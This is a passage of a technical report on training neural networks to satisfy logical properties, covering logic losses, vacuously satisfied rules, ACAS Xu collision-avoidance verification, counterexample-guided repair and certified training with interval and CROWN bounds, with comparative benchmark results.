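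Their remedy gives each part of an "or" its own weight:

$$L(A_1 \vee \dots \vee A_k) = \min_{\tau}\, \sum_i \tau_i L(A_i), \qquad \tau_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \tau_i = 1.$$

For "and", the minimum becomes a maximum. The weights τ change gradually as the network trains, so both ways of satisfying the rule can influence early training. A statistical model of the violations also sets the balance between the two losses, instead of a hand-chosen value, and the logic loss counts for more as the average violation shrinks. With this method, the network recognised 97.7% of the sixes, and overall accuracy rose from 89.4% to 98.8%.

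The method also did well at predicting shortest distances in a graph, where predictions should be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. DL2 raised satisfaction from 43.9% to 65.3% but increased the mean squared error from 8.90 to 14.21. The new method raised satisfaction to 69.0% and lowered the error to 7.09, so at least some of the accuracy lost with a logic loss is due to the training method and not the property. Li and colleagues measured satisfaction only on test inputs, without attacks or a verifier.

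Their loss does not rule out the shortcut, though. Once the weights settle, the "or" is the plain minimum, so a network that makes the premise false everywhere has a loss of zero. In July 2026, *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* reported repeating the digit task with 10,000 training samples and five epochs. Li and colleagues' method then recognised none of the sixes, and overall accuracy was 83.5%. The shorter training may have caused this, but the original success was evidently fragile.

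Two other methods did learn the digit in that test. DeepStochLog, which combines networks with probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7% of the sixes, and the paper's own method, which encodes rules as matrices, recognised 92.3%. The matrix method penalises a violated rule in essentially the same way as Łukasiewicz logic, which collapsed on CIFAR-10. So the choice of implication alone doesn't determine whether a network takes the shortcut.

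### Why a verifier would approve, and what to check

A verifier checks only the formula it is given, and an if-then rule is true whenever its premise is false, so a network can satisfy a property without classifying well. Consider a network that ignores its input and always gives ship 0.9 and airplane 0.05, with the other eight classes sharing the rest. Nine of the ten CIFAR-10 rules then have false premises. The remaining rule, for ships, requires airplane to score at least as high as deer, which it does. Simple interval bounds would prove the whole property for every image at every radius, giving 100% verified satisfaction with 10% accuracy.

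Reporting accuracy beside verified satisfaction exposes such a network, as does multiplying the two, which is how Flinkow and colleagues ranked networks in 2026. However, the product doesn't show which factor is low, and any error in the satisfaction score carries over into it. Gödel logic has the highest product in the CIFAR-10 results, at 51%, although the paper highlights Goguen as the best. But given the Gödel network's random-point score in the table, a product based on true satisfaction could be at most about 38%.

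Neither check detects every property that is satisfied emptily. Flinkow and colleagues trained a digit classifier with two rules. Under the first, if the even digits have a total probability of at least 0.6, the even digits other than the true one must together be at least three times as probable as the odd digits. The second rule swaps even and odd. With Łukasiewicz, Reichenbach, sigmoidal Reichenbach and Yager logic, one rule was vacuous for every image and the other for none. Attack-based satisfaction was still above 99.5%, and accuracy stayed near 91%, about the same as the baseline.

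A network can do this and still classify correctly. When shown a 7, it can assign a probability of 0.25 to "7" and 0.15 to each of the five even digits. The 7 still has the highest probability, the even digits total 0.75, which is exactly three times 0.25, and the rule for odd digits never applies. The network has learned that a 7 resembles the even digits, which is the opposite of what was intended.

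Counting the cases where a rule is vacuous, meaning its premise is false, reveals the problem. About half of the digits are even, so each rule should be vacuous about half the time, and a rate of 0% or 100% is a warning. A verifier can make the count rigorous with a second query for each region that checks whether the premise is false throughout. If it is, proving the rule does not show whether the conclusion holds.

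For the cat rule, verified accuracy also helps. The most probable of ten classes always has a probability of at least 0.1, so the premise is true for any cat photograph that the network classifies correctly. The premise could still be false elsewhere in the box.

The most direct protection is to rewrite the property so that its premise does not depend on the network's output. In "If the label is cat, then dog must outscore frog", the premise depends only on the data set, so no change to the weights can make it false. The 2026 clothing and footwear property has this form. Using QLL's implication would not give the same protection, because training can lower its loss just as fast by making the premise less true as by making the conclusion truer. Ordinary robustness properties also avoid this shortcut, since their only premise is that the input lies in the box. A network that answers "dog" to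 every photograph still satisfies the rewritten cat rule, so accuracy has to be reported beside the proof rate.

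## Aircraft collision avoidance and other controllers

Properties of controllers usually avoid the false-premise shortcut because their premises concern sensor readings. The standard example is ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system. Two groups have trained its networks with property losses and obtained a proof for every network they tried. One group computed the loss on proved bounds and the other at counterexamples from a verifier, so neither relied on the gradient attacks used in the experiments with DL2, the fuzzy logics and QLL.

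### ACAS Xu and its ten properties

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on horizontal turns. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a proposed replacement that uses 45 neural networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

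Each network has six layers of 50 ReLUs. Its inputs are the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of the five advisories, and the lowest score marks the best one.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked them with Reluplex, a forerunner of Marabou. In the table, COC stands for "clear of conflict".

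| | Situation | Requirement | Networks | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | COC score at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 | 0 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | COC not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching | COC not the best | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly | COC not the best | 42 | 42 | 0 |
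| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right the best | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Intruder far away and not ahead | COC the best | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, last advisory weak left | COC or weak left the best | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | Intruder near, last advisory weak right | Strong left the best | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | COC the best | 1 | 1 | 0 |

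These formulas vary more in structure than those for image robustness. Properties 2, 3 and 4 are an "or" of four comparisons, properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 are an "and" of four, and property 8 is an "or" of two "ands". Property 1 has the same weakness seen in the digit experiment, because subtracting a constant from all five scores would satisfy it without changing any advisory.

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 cases, refuted 36 and timed out on five. The finished cases took about ten days of computing. The original networks therefore did far better than ordinary image classifiers, for which verifiers could prove almost nothing. Without property 2, Reluplex proved 129 of 135 cases, so a logic loss has little room to improve the success rate.

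Most networks fail property 2, so it is an obvious target for training, though Katz and colleagues report that the violations were later judged acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they may advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. The share of networks that satisfy property 2 after training can therefore fairly be used to judge the training method, but it is a poor measure of aircraft safety. The violation of property 8 was more serious because it confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that simulations had already shown.

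### Property 2 as a loss

Property 2 applies when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 kilometres) and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 or more. Filling in the remaining limits from the sensor ranges of property 7 gives the box

$$\rho\in[55947.691,\,60760],\quad \theta,\psi\in[-\pi,\pi],\quad v_{\text{own}}\in[1145,\,1200],\quad v_{\text{int}}\in[0,\,60],$$

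where ρ is the distance, θ the angle to the intruder, ψ its relative heading and the two v's the speeds. Since a high score is bad, COC is not the worst advisory if at least one other score is higher:

$$(y_{\text{COC}}<y_{\text{WL}})\vee(y_{\text{COC}}<y_{\text{WR}})\vee(y_{\text{COC}}<y_{\text{SL}})\vee(y_{\text{COC}}<y_{\text{SR}}).$$

W and S stand for weak and strong, L and R for left and right. Ignoring exact ties, the DL2 loss is the product of the four violations max(y_COC − y_i, 0).

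Suppose COC scores 2 and the others score 1.9, 1.5, 1 and 1. The property fails by only 0.1, so raising the second score slightly would satisfy it. The DL2 loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.05, and its slope is steepest for the comparison that is closest to holding. QLL gives 0.07 at p = 5 but −0.81 at p = 1, which would count as satisfied. The gradient still points in the right direction at p = 1, but the loss value can't be used to judge progress.

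Such a property is easy to write down incorrectly. Flinkow and colleagues use property 2 as an example in their 2025 framework and state the intruder's speed limit correctly, but then list 60 feet per second as a lower bound of the box. That box would contain every intruder faster than the limit and almost none of the intended ones. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) write the property with an "or" that also compares COC with itself, so every network satisfies it. In *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) reverse the scores so that the highest is best, and property 2 then says that COC must not have the lowest score.

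The first two problems are probably only misprints. Flinkow and colleagues did not train on this property, and the verifier that Boetius and colleagues used did find violations. But using one formula for both training and verification, as Vehicle allows, does not protect against such errors, because the network would learn the wrong property and the verifier would correctly prove it. Testing the formula on a known counterexample before training would catch all three.

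### One region and almost no data in it

Property 2 has a single region for each network, so the logic loss at the worst point of that region does not depend on the data points in the batch. Training can therefore run one thorough attack per weight update instead of a short attack for every example.

The box has only five input dimensions, so a verifier can make progress by splitting it into smaller boxes, which would be impractical for an image with 784 pixels. The box also covers much more of the input range than the boxes around images do. For example, both angles can take any value in property 2, and property 7 covers the entire sensor range.

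Gradient attacks can fail even on networks with few inputs. Boetius and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from ten random starts on the ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2. They report that it generally failed to find counterexamples. The search probably got stuck at local optima. A flat loss cannot explain the failures, because the function they attacked does not flatten out once the property holds.

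Logic losses could have the same problem, because they depend on the same kind of attack. Even QLL, which keeps widening the margin where the property already holds, might not remove a violation that the attack missed. This is still a prediction, since none of the experiments with DL2, fuzzy logic or QLL described so far used ACAS Xu.

Another obstacle is that the developers never released the training data. Researchers usually sample sensor readings at random and label them with the original networks. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019) drew 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points this way in *ART*. Boetius and colleagues also trained on random samples, then compared the repaired and original networks on a grid of more than 24 million points, leaving out counterexamples. The open HorizontalCAS tables, which cover a similar collision avoidance problem, are another source of labels.

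When the labels come from the original network, accuracy measures agreement with that network, including its mistakes. It is also a poor measure of behaviour inside a property's region. The box for property 2 takes up about 0.02% of the sensor space, so 10,000 uniform samples would contain about two points from it. For property 3, the share is about one in 40 million. A network could give different advice from the original throughout either region without a visible drop in accuracy.

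Property 2 also need not conflict with accuracy, because it restricts which advisory is worst, while accuracy depends on which is best. In the example above, raising the score of 1.9 to 2.1 satisfies the property without changing the best advisory. Any accuracy lost in training for property 2 therefore comes from the training method.

### ART: a loss whose zero is a proof

ART, short for "Abstraction Refinement-guided Training", translates the formula into a loss in the usual way. It measures how far the outputs are from satisfying each comparison, takes the maximum for "and" and the minimum for "or", and gives a loss of zero when the formula holds. ART then computes bounds on the outputs for a whole box of inputs and uses the largest loss that the bounds allow, instead of evaluating the loss at an attack point. If training brings this largest loss to zero, the property is proved for the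 whole box.

Bounds over a large input box are loose, which can make training penalize violations that don't exist. ART therefore splits the boxes with the largest losses during training. To choose which input to split, it multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to each input's range by the width of that range.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether a car should report or ignore an object. The property requires "report" to score higher than "ignore" for objects in front of the car that are stationary or approaching. Bounds on the whole region allow "report" to score as low as −4.25 and "ignore" as high as 7.625, so "ignore" could lead by up to 11.875. After the region is cut once along each input, the largest possible lead in any of the smaller boxes is 9.125. At least 2.75 of the original lead therefore came from loose bounds. The network does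 violate the property, however, because one approaching object scores 1.5 for "report" and 5.25 for "ignore". Training removed the violation after 11 rounds, by which time ART had cut the region into 76 boxes.

For ACAS Xu, Lin and colleagues used tighter linear bounds and started from the original weights where available. They counted 36 of the 45 networks as violating at least one property. After training, all 45 provably satisfied every property that applied to them. Training took about 69 seconds per network on average.

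Mean agreement with the original networks was 96.1% for the 36 unsafe networks and 96.3% for the nine that were already safe. When training did not use splitting, 42 networks were proved safe, and mean agreement was about two percentage points lower.

Agreement fell by almost four percentage points even for the nine safe networks, which had no violations to remove. Some of that drop may come from retraining on only 10,000 data points. The rest presumably comes from changing the network until the bounds are tight enough for a proof.

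Leino and colleagues state that ART made all 45 networks safe but lowered accuracy by nearly six percentage points, with accuracies of 94.4% and 94.3%. These figures match Lin and colleagues' results without splitting, in which three networks were not proved safe. The results in which all 45 were proved safe imply a smaller drop of just under four points.

Lin and colleagues also ran the experiment here that comes closest to directly testing a logic loss on ACAS Xu. They trained eight representative networks with the same distance to the formula, but computed it at single points instead of on bounds. One version used 5,000 random points from the property regions, and the other used counterexamples from the verifier ReluVal. Both versions failed to enforce the properties in most cases and could reduce accuracy considerably.

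The failure with counterexamples is more interesting because a complete verifier misses no violations. But the loss fell to zero as soon as a counterexample disappeared, so it did not reward a margin. Lin and colleagues also stopped training after 20 epochs, when they saw no further improvement. The repair experiments below suggest that these details matter.

ART does not always reach zero loss. On a second benchmark, a network reads the distances, speeds and directions of two vehicles and predicts whether they will collide. The benchmark has 500 robustness properties around particular data points. The network supplied with the benchmark satisfied 328 of them, while the network trained with ART had proofs for 481. Accuracy fell from 99.87% to 96.83%, about 24 times as many errors. Lin and colleagues chose their own architecture for this test, so not all of the difference is due to the loss.

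### Counterexample-guided repair

Counterexample-guided repair starts from a trained network and alternates between a verifier and further training:

1. The verifier looks for a counterexample in the property's region.
2. Training adjusts the weights until the property holds at every counterexample found so far, while keeping the prediction loss low.
3. The process repeats until the verifier proves that no counterexample is left.

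Boetius and colleagues took the second step from SpecRepair, an earlier tool that two of them helped to develop. This step adds a penalty, effectively a logic loss, for the violation at each stored counterexample and increases the penalty's weight if violations remain.

They applied the method to 34 networks that violate property 2, one fewer than Katz and colleagues had counted. The two groups used different verifiers, and Reluplex's floating-point arithmetic did not guarantee correct verdicts. Each repair had a three-hour limit. The last column gives the successful repairs' median agreement with the original network.

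| Source of counterexamples | Networks repaired | Median agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, stopping at the first counterexample | 34 of 34 | 99.5% |
| Verifier, finding the worst counterexample | 28 of 34 | 99.6% |
| SpecAttack first, then the verifier | 34 of 34 | 99.6% |

SpecAttack, a global search, found counterexamples about ten times faster than the verifier on these networks. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so it suits a controller with five inputs but not an image classifier. Training with a logic loss could use SpecAttack instead of a gradient attack, though Boetius and colleagues did not try this.

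The agreement figures look better than ART's, but ART had to satisfy every property that applies to a network, while the repairs targeted only property 2. Such a repair could violate other properties. For example, lowering COC's score everywhere would help with property 2, but it could make COC the best advisory when an intruder is directly ahead, which properties 3 and 4 forbid. A repaired network's other properties therefore need to be checked again before anyone can call it safe.

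The medians also obscure one odd result. With SpecAttack, one repaired network agreed with its original on only 14.5% of the grid. The other repair of the same network agreed on 99.5%, even though it changed the scores at least as much on average. The 14.5% may be a misprint, or the best two scores may be so close on most of the grid that small changes reverse their order.

Even with a perfect verifier, the procedure might never end. Boetius and colleagues give an example in which the network is θ − x, the input x lies between 0 and 1, and the output must not be negative. The only weight is θ, and training keeps it as small as the known counterexamples allow. Suppose the verifier first returns x = 1/6. Training sets θ to 1/6, the verifier returns 1/4, training sets θ to 1/4, and the verifier returns 3/10. If the counterexamples continue towards 1/2, θ never exceeds 1/2, although the property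 requires θ to be at least 1. A verifier that always returned the worst counterexample would have returned x = 1 first.

A small margin also solves the problem. If training always raises θ at least a fixed amount c beyond the latest counterexample, repair ends after at most about 1/c rounds. SpecRepair requires such a margin, set to 0.0001 in these experiments. It is an open question whether repair must terminate for ReLU networks on bounded regions, even if it always uses the worst counterexamples. In practice, Boetius and colleagues saw no sign of endless repair. Their repairs failed because they reached the time limit or because training could not remove the known counterexamples.

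The contrast with Lin and colleagues' failed attempt suggests that a loss at single points can lead to proofs if the right points keep being added and the weight on the loss can grow. But the comparison isn't controlled, since the two groups also enforced different properties and allowed different amounts of time.

### Correcting the output instead

Leino and colleagues add a final layer to the network instead of training it on the properties. The layer checks whether the sensor readings fall in a property's region and, if the scores break the property, rearranges them. They reverse the scores so that the highest wins, which means property 2 fails if COC scores 100 and the others score 900, 300, 140 and 500. The layer can change the scores to 300 for COC and 900, 140, 100 and 500 for the others, so that COC is no longer last and the advisory with 900 still wins.

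With this layer, all 45 networks satisfied the properties, agreed with the original networks on every test point and took about 0.26 milliseconds longer per input. The method covers nine of the ten properties, leaving out property 1 because it limits the size of a score rather than its rank.

This approach is hard for any logic loss to beat on ACAS Xu, because it requires no retraining and no verifier. However, it works only when the properties concern just the order of the outputs and a program can recognise their regions at run time. It also overrides the network's errors without correcting the network itself, so advice can change abruptly at the edge of a region.

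### A gliding drone

Flinkow and colleagues (2025) chose a different controller for their own experiment because the ACAS Xu data were unavailable. It steers a glider modelled on the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber by moving the glider's centre of mass. The glider should descend along a straight line. The network has two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units. It takes six measurements of speed, angle and position as input and outputs a number between 0.181 and 0.193.

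The table shows the percentage of test points at which each of four properties still held under an attack, and the prediction error as a multiple of the baseline's.

| Property | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logics | Error, DL2 | Error, fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Far above the line: pitch down | 34.4 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 2. Near the line at a suitable angle: moderate output | 0 | 95.3 | 82.8 to 85.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 to 3.1 |
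| 3. Just above the line, fast and pitching down: pitch up | 0 | 95.3 | 92.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 4. Near the line: output changes slowly | 0 | 71.9 | 93.8 | 5.1 | 6.0 |

For property 1, attack-based satisfaction rose from 34.38% to 98.44%, while the error nearly doubled. All the satisfaction percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 test points, so 98.44% would mean that all but one satisfied the property. The typical error is about 3% of the output range for the baseline and about 18% for the fuzzy network trained on property 4.

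The results for property 2 are little help in judging which fuzzy logic is best. The output has to lie between 0.184 and 0.19, and it can't break both limits at once. One comparison is therefore always fully true, and every fuzzy "and" returns the value of the other comparison. The four fuzzy logics had the same loss in theory, so the gap of three percentage points between their results reflects numerical differences or chance.

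Flinkow and colleagues did not run a verifier on these networks. As in the digit experiment, survival rates under attack do not show how many proofs to expect. The attack was stronger here, with 50 steps and 80 restarts in only six dimensions. Verification should be manageable, since the network has 96 ReLUs, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network, and the first three properties each limit only one output.

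Two of the regions need attention before anyone runs that check. In the original case study by Colin Kessler and colleagues, some limits on the glider's height depend on its own horizontal position, so those regions have sloping edges. Boxes cannot have sloping edges, so Flinkow and colleagues use the horizontal position of a data point instead. As printed, this leaves the glider's own horizontal position unconstrained. For a data point late in the flight, the box for "far above the line" then includes gliders far below the line, and property 1 requires them to pitch down.

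The printed region for property 3 is empty, because it requires a velocity of at most −0.3 metres per second, but that velocity ranges from 0.97 to 3.49. Every network would therefore satisfy the property as printed. The baseline failed at every random point, so the experiment must have used a different condition.

Proofs of all four properties would not show that the glider can follow its line, because a verifier could prove them for a controller that doesn't steer. A controller that always outputs 0.187, the middle of the range, pitches down enough for property 1, stays within the limits of property 2 and pitches up enough for property 3. It also satisfies property 4 because its output never changes.

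## Training on proved bounds instead of attacks

Certified training computes a proved upper bound on how badly any point in a region could violate the property, and gradient descent lowers that bound. It doesn't need to search for a violating point. The method works very well for classification robustness on handwritten digits. On colour photographs it reduces accuracy a lot, and researchers have rarely tried it on the more varied formulas that logic losses can express.

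### Interval bounds, layer by layer

The usual way to compute the limit is interval bound propagation (IBP), the interval arithmetic from the first section of this report applied at every training step. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, turned it into a practical training method. They describe a box by its centre μ and its radius r in each coordinate. A layer that multiplies by the weights W and adds the constants b changes them to

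$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The centre moves as any ordinary input would. The radii only add up, because |W| has no minus signs that could make two of them cancel. A ReLU acts on the two ends of each interval, so the new interval runs from max(0, μ′ − r′) to max(0, μ′ + r′), and half the sum and half the difference of these ends give the next centre and radius. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

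In the two-ReLU example, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and x lies in [−1, 1], so the input has centre 0 and radius 1. The first layer's weights are 1 and −1, so both units also have centre 0 and radius 1. The ReLUs turn [−1, 1] into [0, 1], which has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The output layer adds the two units, giving centre 1 and radius 1, which is the same interval [0, 2] as before. The upper end is too high because the weights 1 and −1 have the same absolute value in |W|.

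For a classifier, Gowal and colleagues build a set of worst-case logits ẑ from the final intervals, taking the lower end for the true class and the upper end for every other class. The training loss is

$$\kappa\,\mathrm{CE}(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat z, y),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, z the logits at the data point and y the label. The second term is at least as large as the cross-entropy anywhere in the box. If it falls below log 2, or about 0.69, the true class has a probability above one half even in the worst case, and the training step has proved classification robustness for that box.

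Gowal and colleagues tighten the bound by merging the last layer with the comparison between classes. Suppose the true class has logit h + 1, a rival has logit h, and h lies in [0, 2]. Bounding the logits separately gives at least 1 for the true class and at most 2 for the rival, which doesn't rule out a win for the rival. Subtracting first shows that the true class always leads by exactly 1.

Training can't start with the full box because the radii grow from layer to layer, and with untrained weights the final intervals would be too wide to be useful. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with a radius of 0 and raise it slowly, while κ falls from 1 to one half. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the current practice, which is to train for some epochs on the ordinary loss, then increase the radius exponentially for the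 first quarter of a ramp-up period and linearly after that. Small initial weights keep the early bounds from exploding.

### Why the weights have to change

IBP can't prove y ≤ 1.5 for the two-ReLU network because the upper bound it computes is 2. Training on the bound can fix this by shrinking the output. With weights 0.75 and −0.75, the bound is exactly 1.5, but the network then computes 0.75|x|, which raises the prediction loss if the correct output is |x|.

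It can also change how the network computes the function without changing the function itself. The first three networks in this table give identical outputs for every x in [−1, 1].

| Network | True maximum | IBP upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(0.75x) + ReLU(−0.75x) | 0.75 | 1.5 |

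In the third network, the inner sum has the interval [0, 2], so 1 minus the sum has the interval [−1, 1]. The extra outer ReLU cuts this to [0, 1], and the output also lies in [0, 1], which excludes the impossible values between 1 and 2.

An attack-based loss is the same for the first three networks, since it depends only on outputs and their outputs are the same. The IBP loss is lowest for the third. Gowal and colleagues report that IBP bounds can be very weak for ordinary networks, but that in practice training with a suitable loss and schedule changes the network until the bounds are tight.

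### CROWN-IBP

Linear bounds avoid some of IBP's looseness without any change to the weights. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the rule for a ReLU whose input z can range from l < 0 to u > 0:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU with whichever of the two lines gives a valid bound, substitutes the weights of the layer below, and repeats until only a linear function of the input remains. For the two-ReLU network, this gives the exact bound of 1 found earlier.

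The lines require l and u for every hidden unit. Computing those with CROWN as well would need further backward passes for the hidden layers, which is too slow for training. CROWN-IBP, which dates from 2020, takes l and u from IBP and runs a single backward pass for the output. Training then uses a mixture,

$$\beta \times \text{CROWN-IBP bound} + (1-\beta)\times \text{IBP bound},$$

and shifts from the first bound towards the second during the ramp-up. The mixture is always valid because both of its parts are. Kaulen and colleagues found that the best final β on CIFAR-10 photographs depends on the radius: fairly high at 2/255 and close to zero at 8/255.

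The tightest bounds often don't train the best networks. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) cites research that attributes this to the loss surface, which tighter bounds can make less smooth and more sensitive to small changes in the weights. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) mentions another finding, that IBP training makes a network's interval bounds tighter while training on other bounds does not. The two-ReLU network shows how this could happen. CROWN-IBP already gives it a bound of 1, so the loss does not push it toward a version that is easier to bound.

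### An upper bound against a lower bound

Let M again be the largest loss in the region, L(a) the loss at the point a that an attack returns, and U the loss computed from proved bounds. Then

$$L(a) \;\le\; M \;\le\; U.$$

Training on a logic loss with an attack lowers L(a), which can fall while the worst violation, M, stays high. Certified training lowers U, a proved upper bound on M. U may fall because M has shrunk or because the bound has become tighter, and both help a verifier.

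Gowal and colleagues use a handwritten 8 to illustrate the risk of relying on attacks. An attack with 200 steps and 10 restarts found no misclassification within a radius of 0.1, but an exhaustive search found a version of the image that the network classified as a 2.

Certified training has the opposite weakness. If U is far above M, gradient descent works to reduce violations that don't exist, which may lower the network's accuracy. The guarantee also covers only the boxes bounded during training, so the boxes around test images still need to be verified.

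### Methods in between

Several newer methods are designed to give a value between L(a) and U. SABR first runs an attack, then places a small box around the point it finds, moved inward if necessary to stay within the original box, and applies IBP only to the small box. In the two-ReLU example, an attack that maximises y might end at x = 1. If the small box has a tenth of the original radius, it is [0.8, 1]. The second ReLU is off throughout this box, so IBP gives an upper limit of 1, which in this case is the true maximum. SABR's loss is not a proved bound, however, because the small box would have missed the worst case if the attack had ended at a lower peak.

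MTL-IBP runs an attack and IBP separately and blends the two losses:

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}.$$

It is ordinary adversarial training at α = 0 and pure IBP at α = 1. A related method, TAPS, uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, so that IBP's overestimate and the attack's underestimate partly cancel.

In AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues add a teacher, a network of the same design as the student that they have already trained against attacks. The student learns to output the teacher's probabilities for the clean image even at attack points, while an IBP term keeps the student's bounds tight. As they lowered the weight of the IBP term from 0.05 to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, accuracy on clean images rose. Verified accuracy also rose at first, but dropped sharply when the weight became too small.

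With all of these methods, a complete verifier produces the proofs only after training, just as it does for a network trained with a logic loss.

### Results on digits and photographs

Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods under the same conditions in CTBench, a 2025 benchmark. Every method used CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network, and the verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues retuned four of the methods with an automated search of 300 training runs per method and benchmark. They kept every network that no other beat on both clean and verified accuracy. In the table, "benchmark" refers to CTBench and "retuned" to the network that Kaulen and colleagues matched against it. Verified accuracy here is the same as verified satisfaction of classification robustness. All figures are percentages of the test images, except where only ten images were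 tried.

| Images, radius | Method | Clean, benchmark | Verified, benchmark | Clean, retuned | Verified, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | Attack only | 99.43 | 0 of 10 tried | – | – |
| | IBP | 98.54 | 93.80 | 98.52 | 94.00 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 98.48 | 93.90 | 97.94 | 93.25 |
| | SABR | 98.66 | 93.68 | 98.75 | 93.55 |
| | MTL-IBP | 98.74 | 93.90 | 98.66 | 93.73 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Attack only | 88.67 | 0 of 10 tried | – | – |
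| | IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 69.18 | 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 76.33 | 60.94 |
| | SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 80.15 | 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 79.87 | 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Attack only | 78.71 | 0 of 10 tried | – | – |
| | IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 | 32.59 | 52.47 | 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.71 | 35.34 | 56.06 | 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 | 54.18 | 35.27 |

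Training on proved bounds lowers clean accuracy only slightly on digits. Ordinary training of the same network reaches 99.50% clean accuracy, about one point more than IBP at a radius of 0.3. At a radius of 0.1, IBP reaches 98.87% clean and 98.26% verified accuracy in CTBench. The drop is much larger on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training reaches 91.27%. The MTL-IBP network in CTBench is 12 points lower at the small radius and 37 points lower at the large one, where it misclassifies almost half of the photographs.

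AD-CERT reports the highest verified accuracy of any ReLU network in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, with 98.53% and 93.98% on digits at radii of 0.1 and 0.3, and 65.08% and 35.84% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 79.21% and 53.69% at the same two radii. These leads are small. AD-CERT beats the MTL-IBP retuned by Kaulen and colleagues by about half a point, and they treat differences up to that size as noise because it was the largest standard deviation they saw between seeds. SortNet, a special architecture that limits how fast the output can change, has the highest verified accuracy in the comparison at 8/255, with 40.39%.

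Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. It raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by almost nine points and its verified accuracy by four points, with no change to the underlying idea. The experiments on logic losses used the same settings for every logic, so similar tuning might change the ranking of the logics too.

Some of the figures are also too optimistic because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose them on separate images, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method.

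The "attack only" rows also need care, because Mao and colleagues tried to verify only ten images per network, and the verifier ran out of time on all of them. With zero successes out of ten, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The small sample is understandable, since testing all 10,000 images could have taken almost four months per network. Unlike most failures in the logic-loss experiments, these did not come from hidden counterexamples. A strong attack found no misclassification for 93.83% of the digits at a radius of 0.3, and the verifier found none in the ten regions it tried. Many of the regions may well be robust, even though the verifier could not prove it in the time allowed.

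Networks trained on bounds can be proved robust on nearly as many images as they withstand attacks on. In CTBench, the IBP network withstands the attack on 94.30% of digits and has proofs for 93.80%. AD-CERT's teacher and student show the same contrast on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The teacher withstands attacks on 72.41% of images, but none of ten proof attempts succeeded. The student withstands attacks on 68.39% and has proofs for 65.08%.

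### From robustness to arbitrary formulas

Classification robustness is an "and" of simple comparisons, and bounds handle "and" well. Give each comparison a margin that is zero or positive when it holds. Suppose a bounding method has shown that the margins of A and B are at least ℓ_A and ℓ_B throughout the region. Then

$$\min_x \min(m_A, m_B) \ge \min(\ell_A, \ell_B), \qquad \min_x \max(m_A, m_B) \ge \max(\ell_A, \ell_B).$$

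The first rule covers "A and B", and its result is exact if ℓ_A and ℓ_B are exact. The second covers "A or B" and is sound, but it succeeds only if one alternative holds throughout the region, whereas the formula allows A to hold at some points and B at others.

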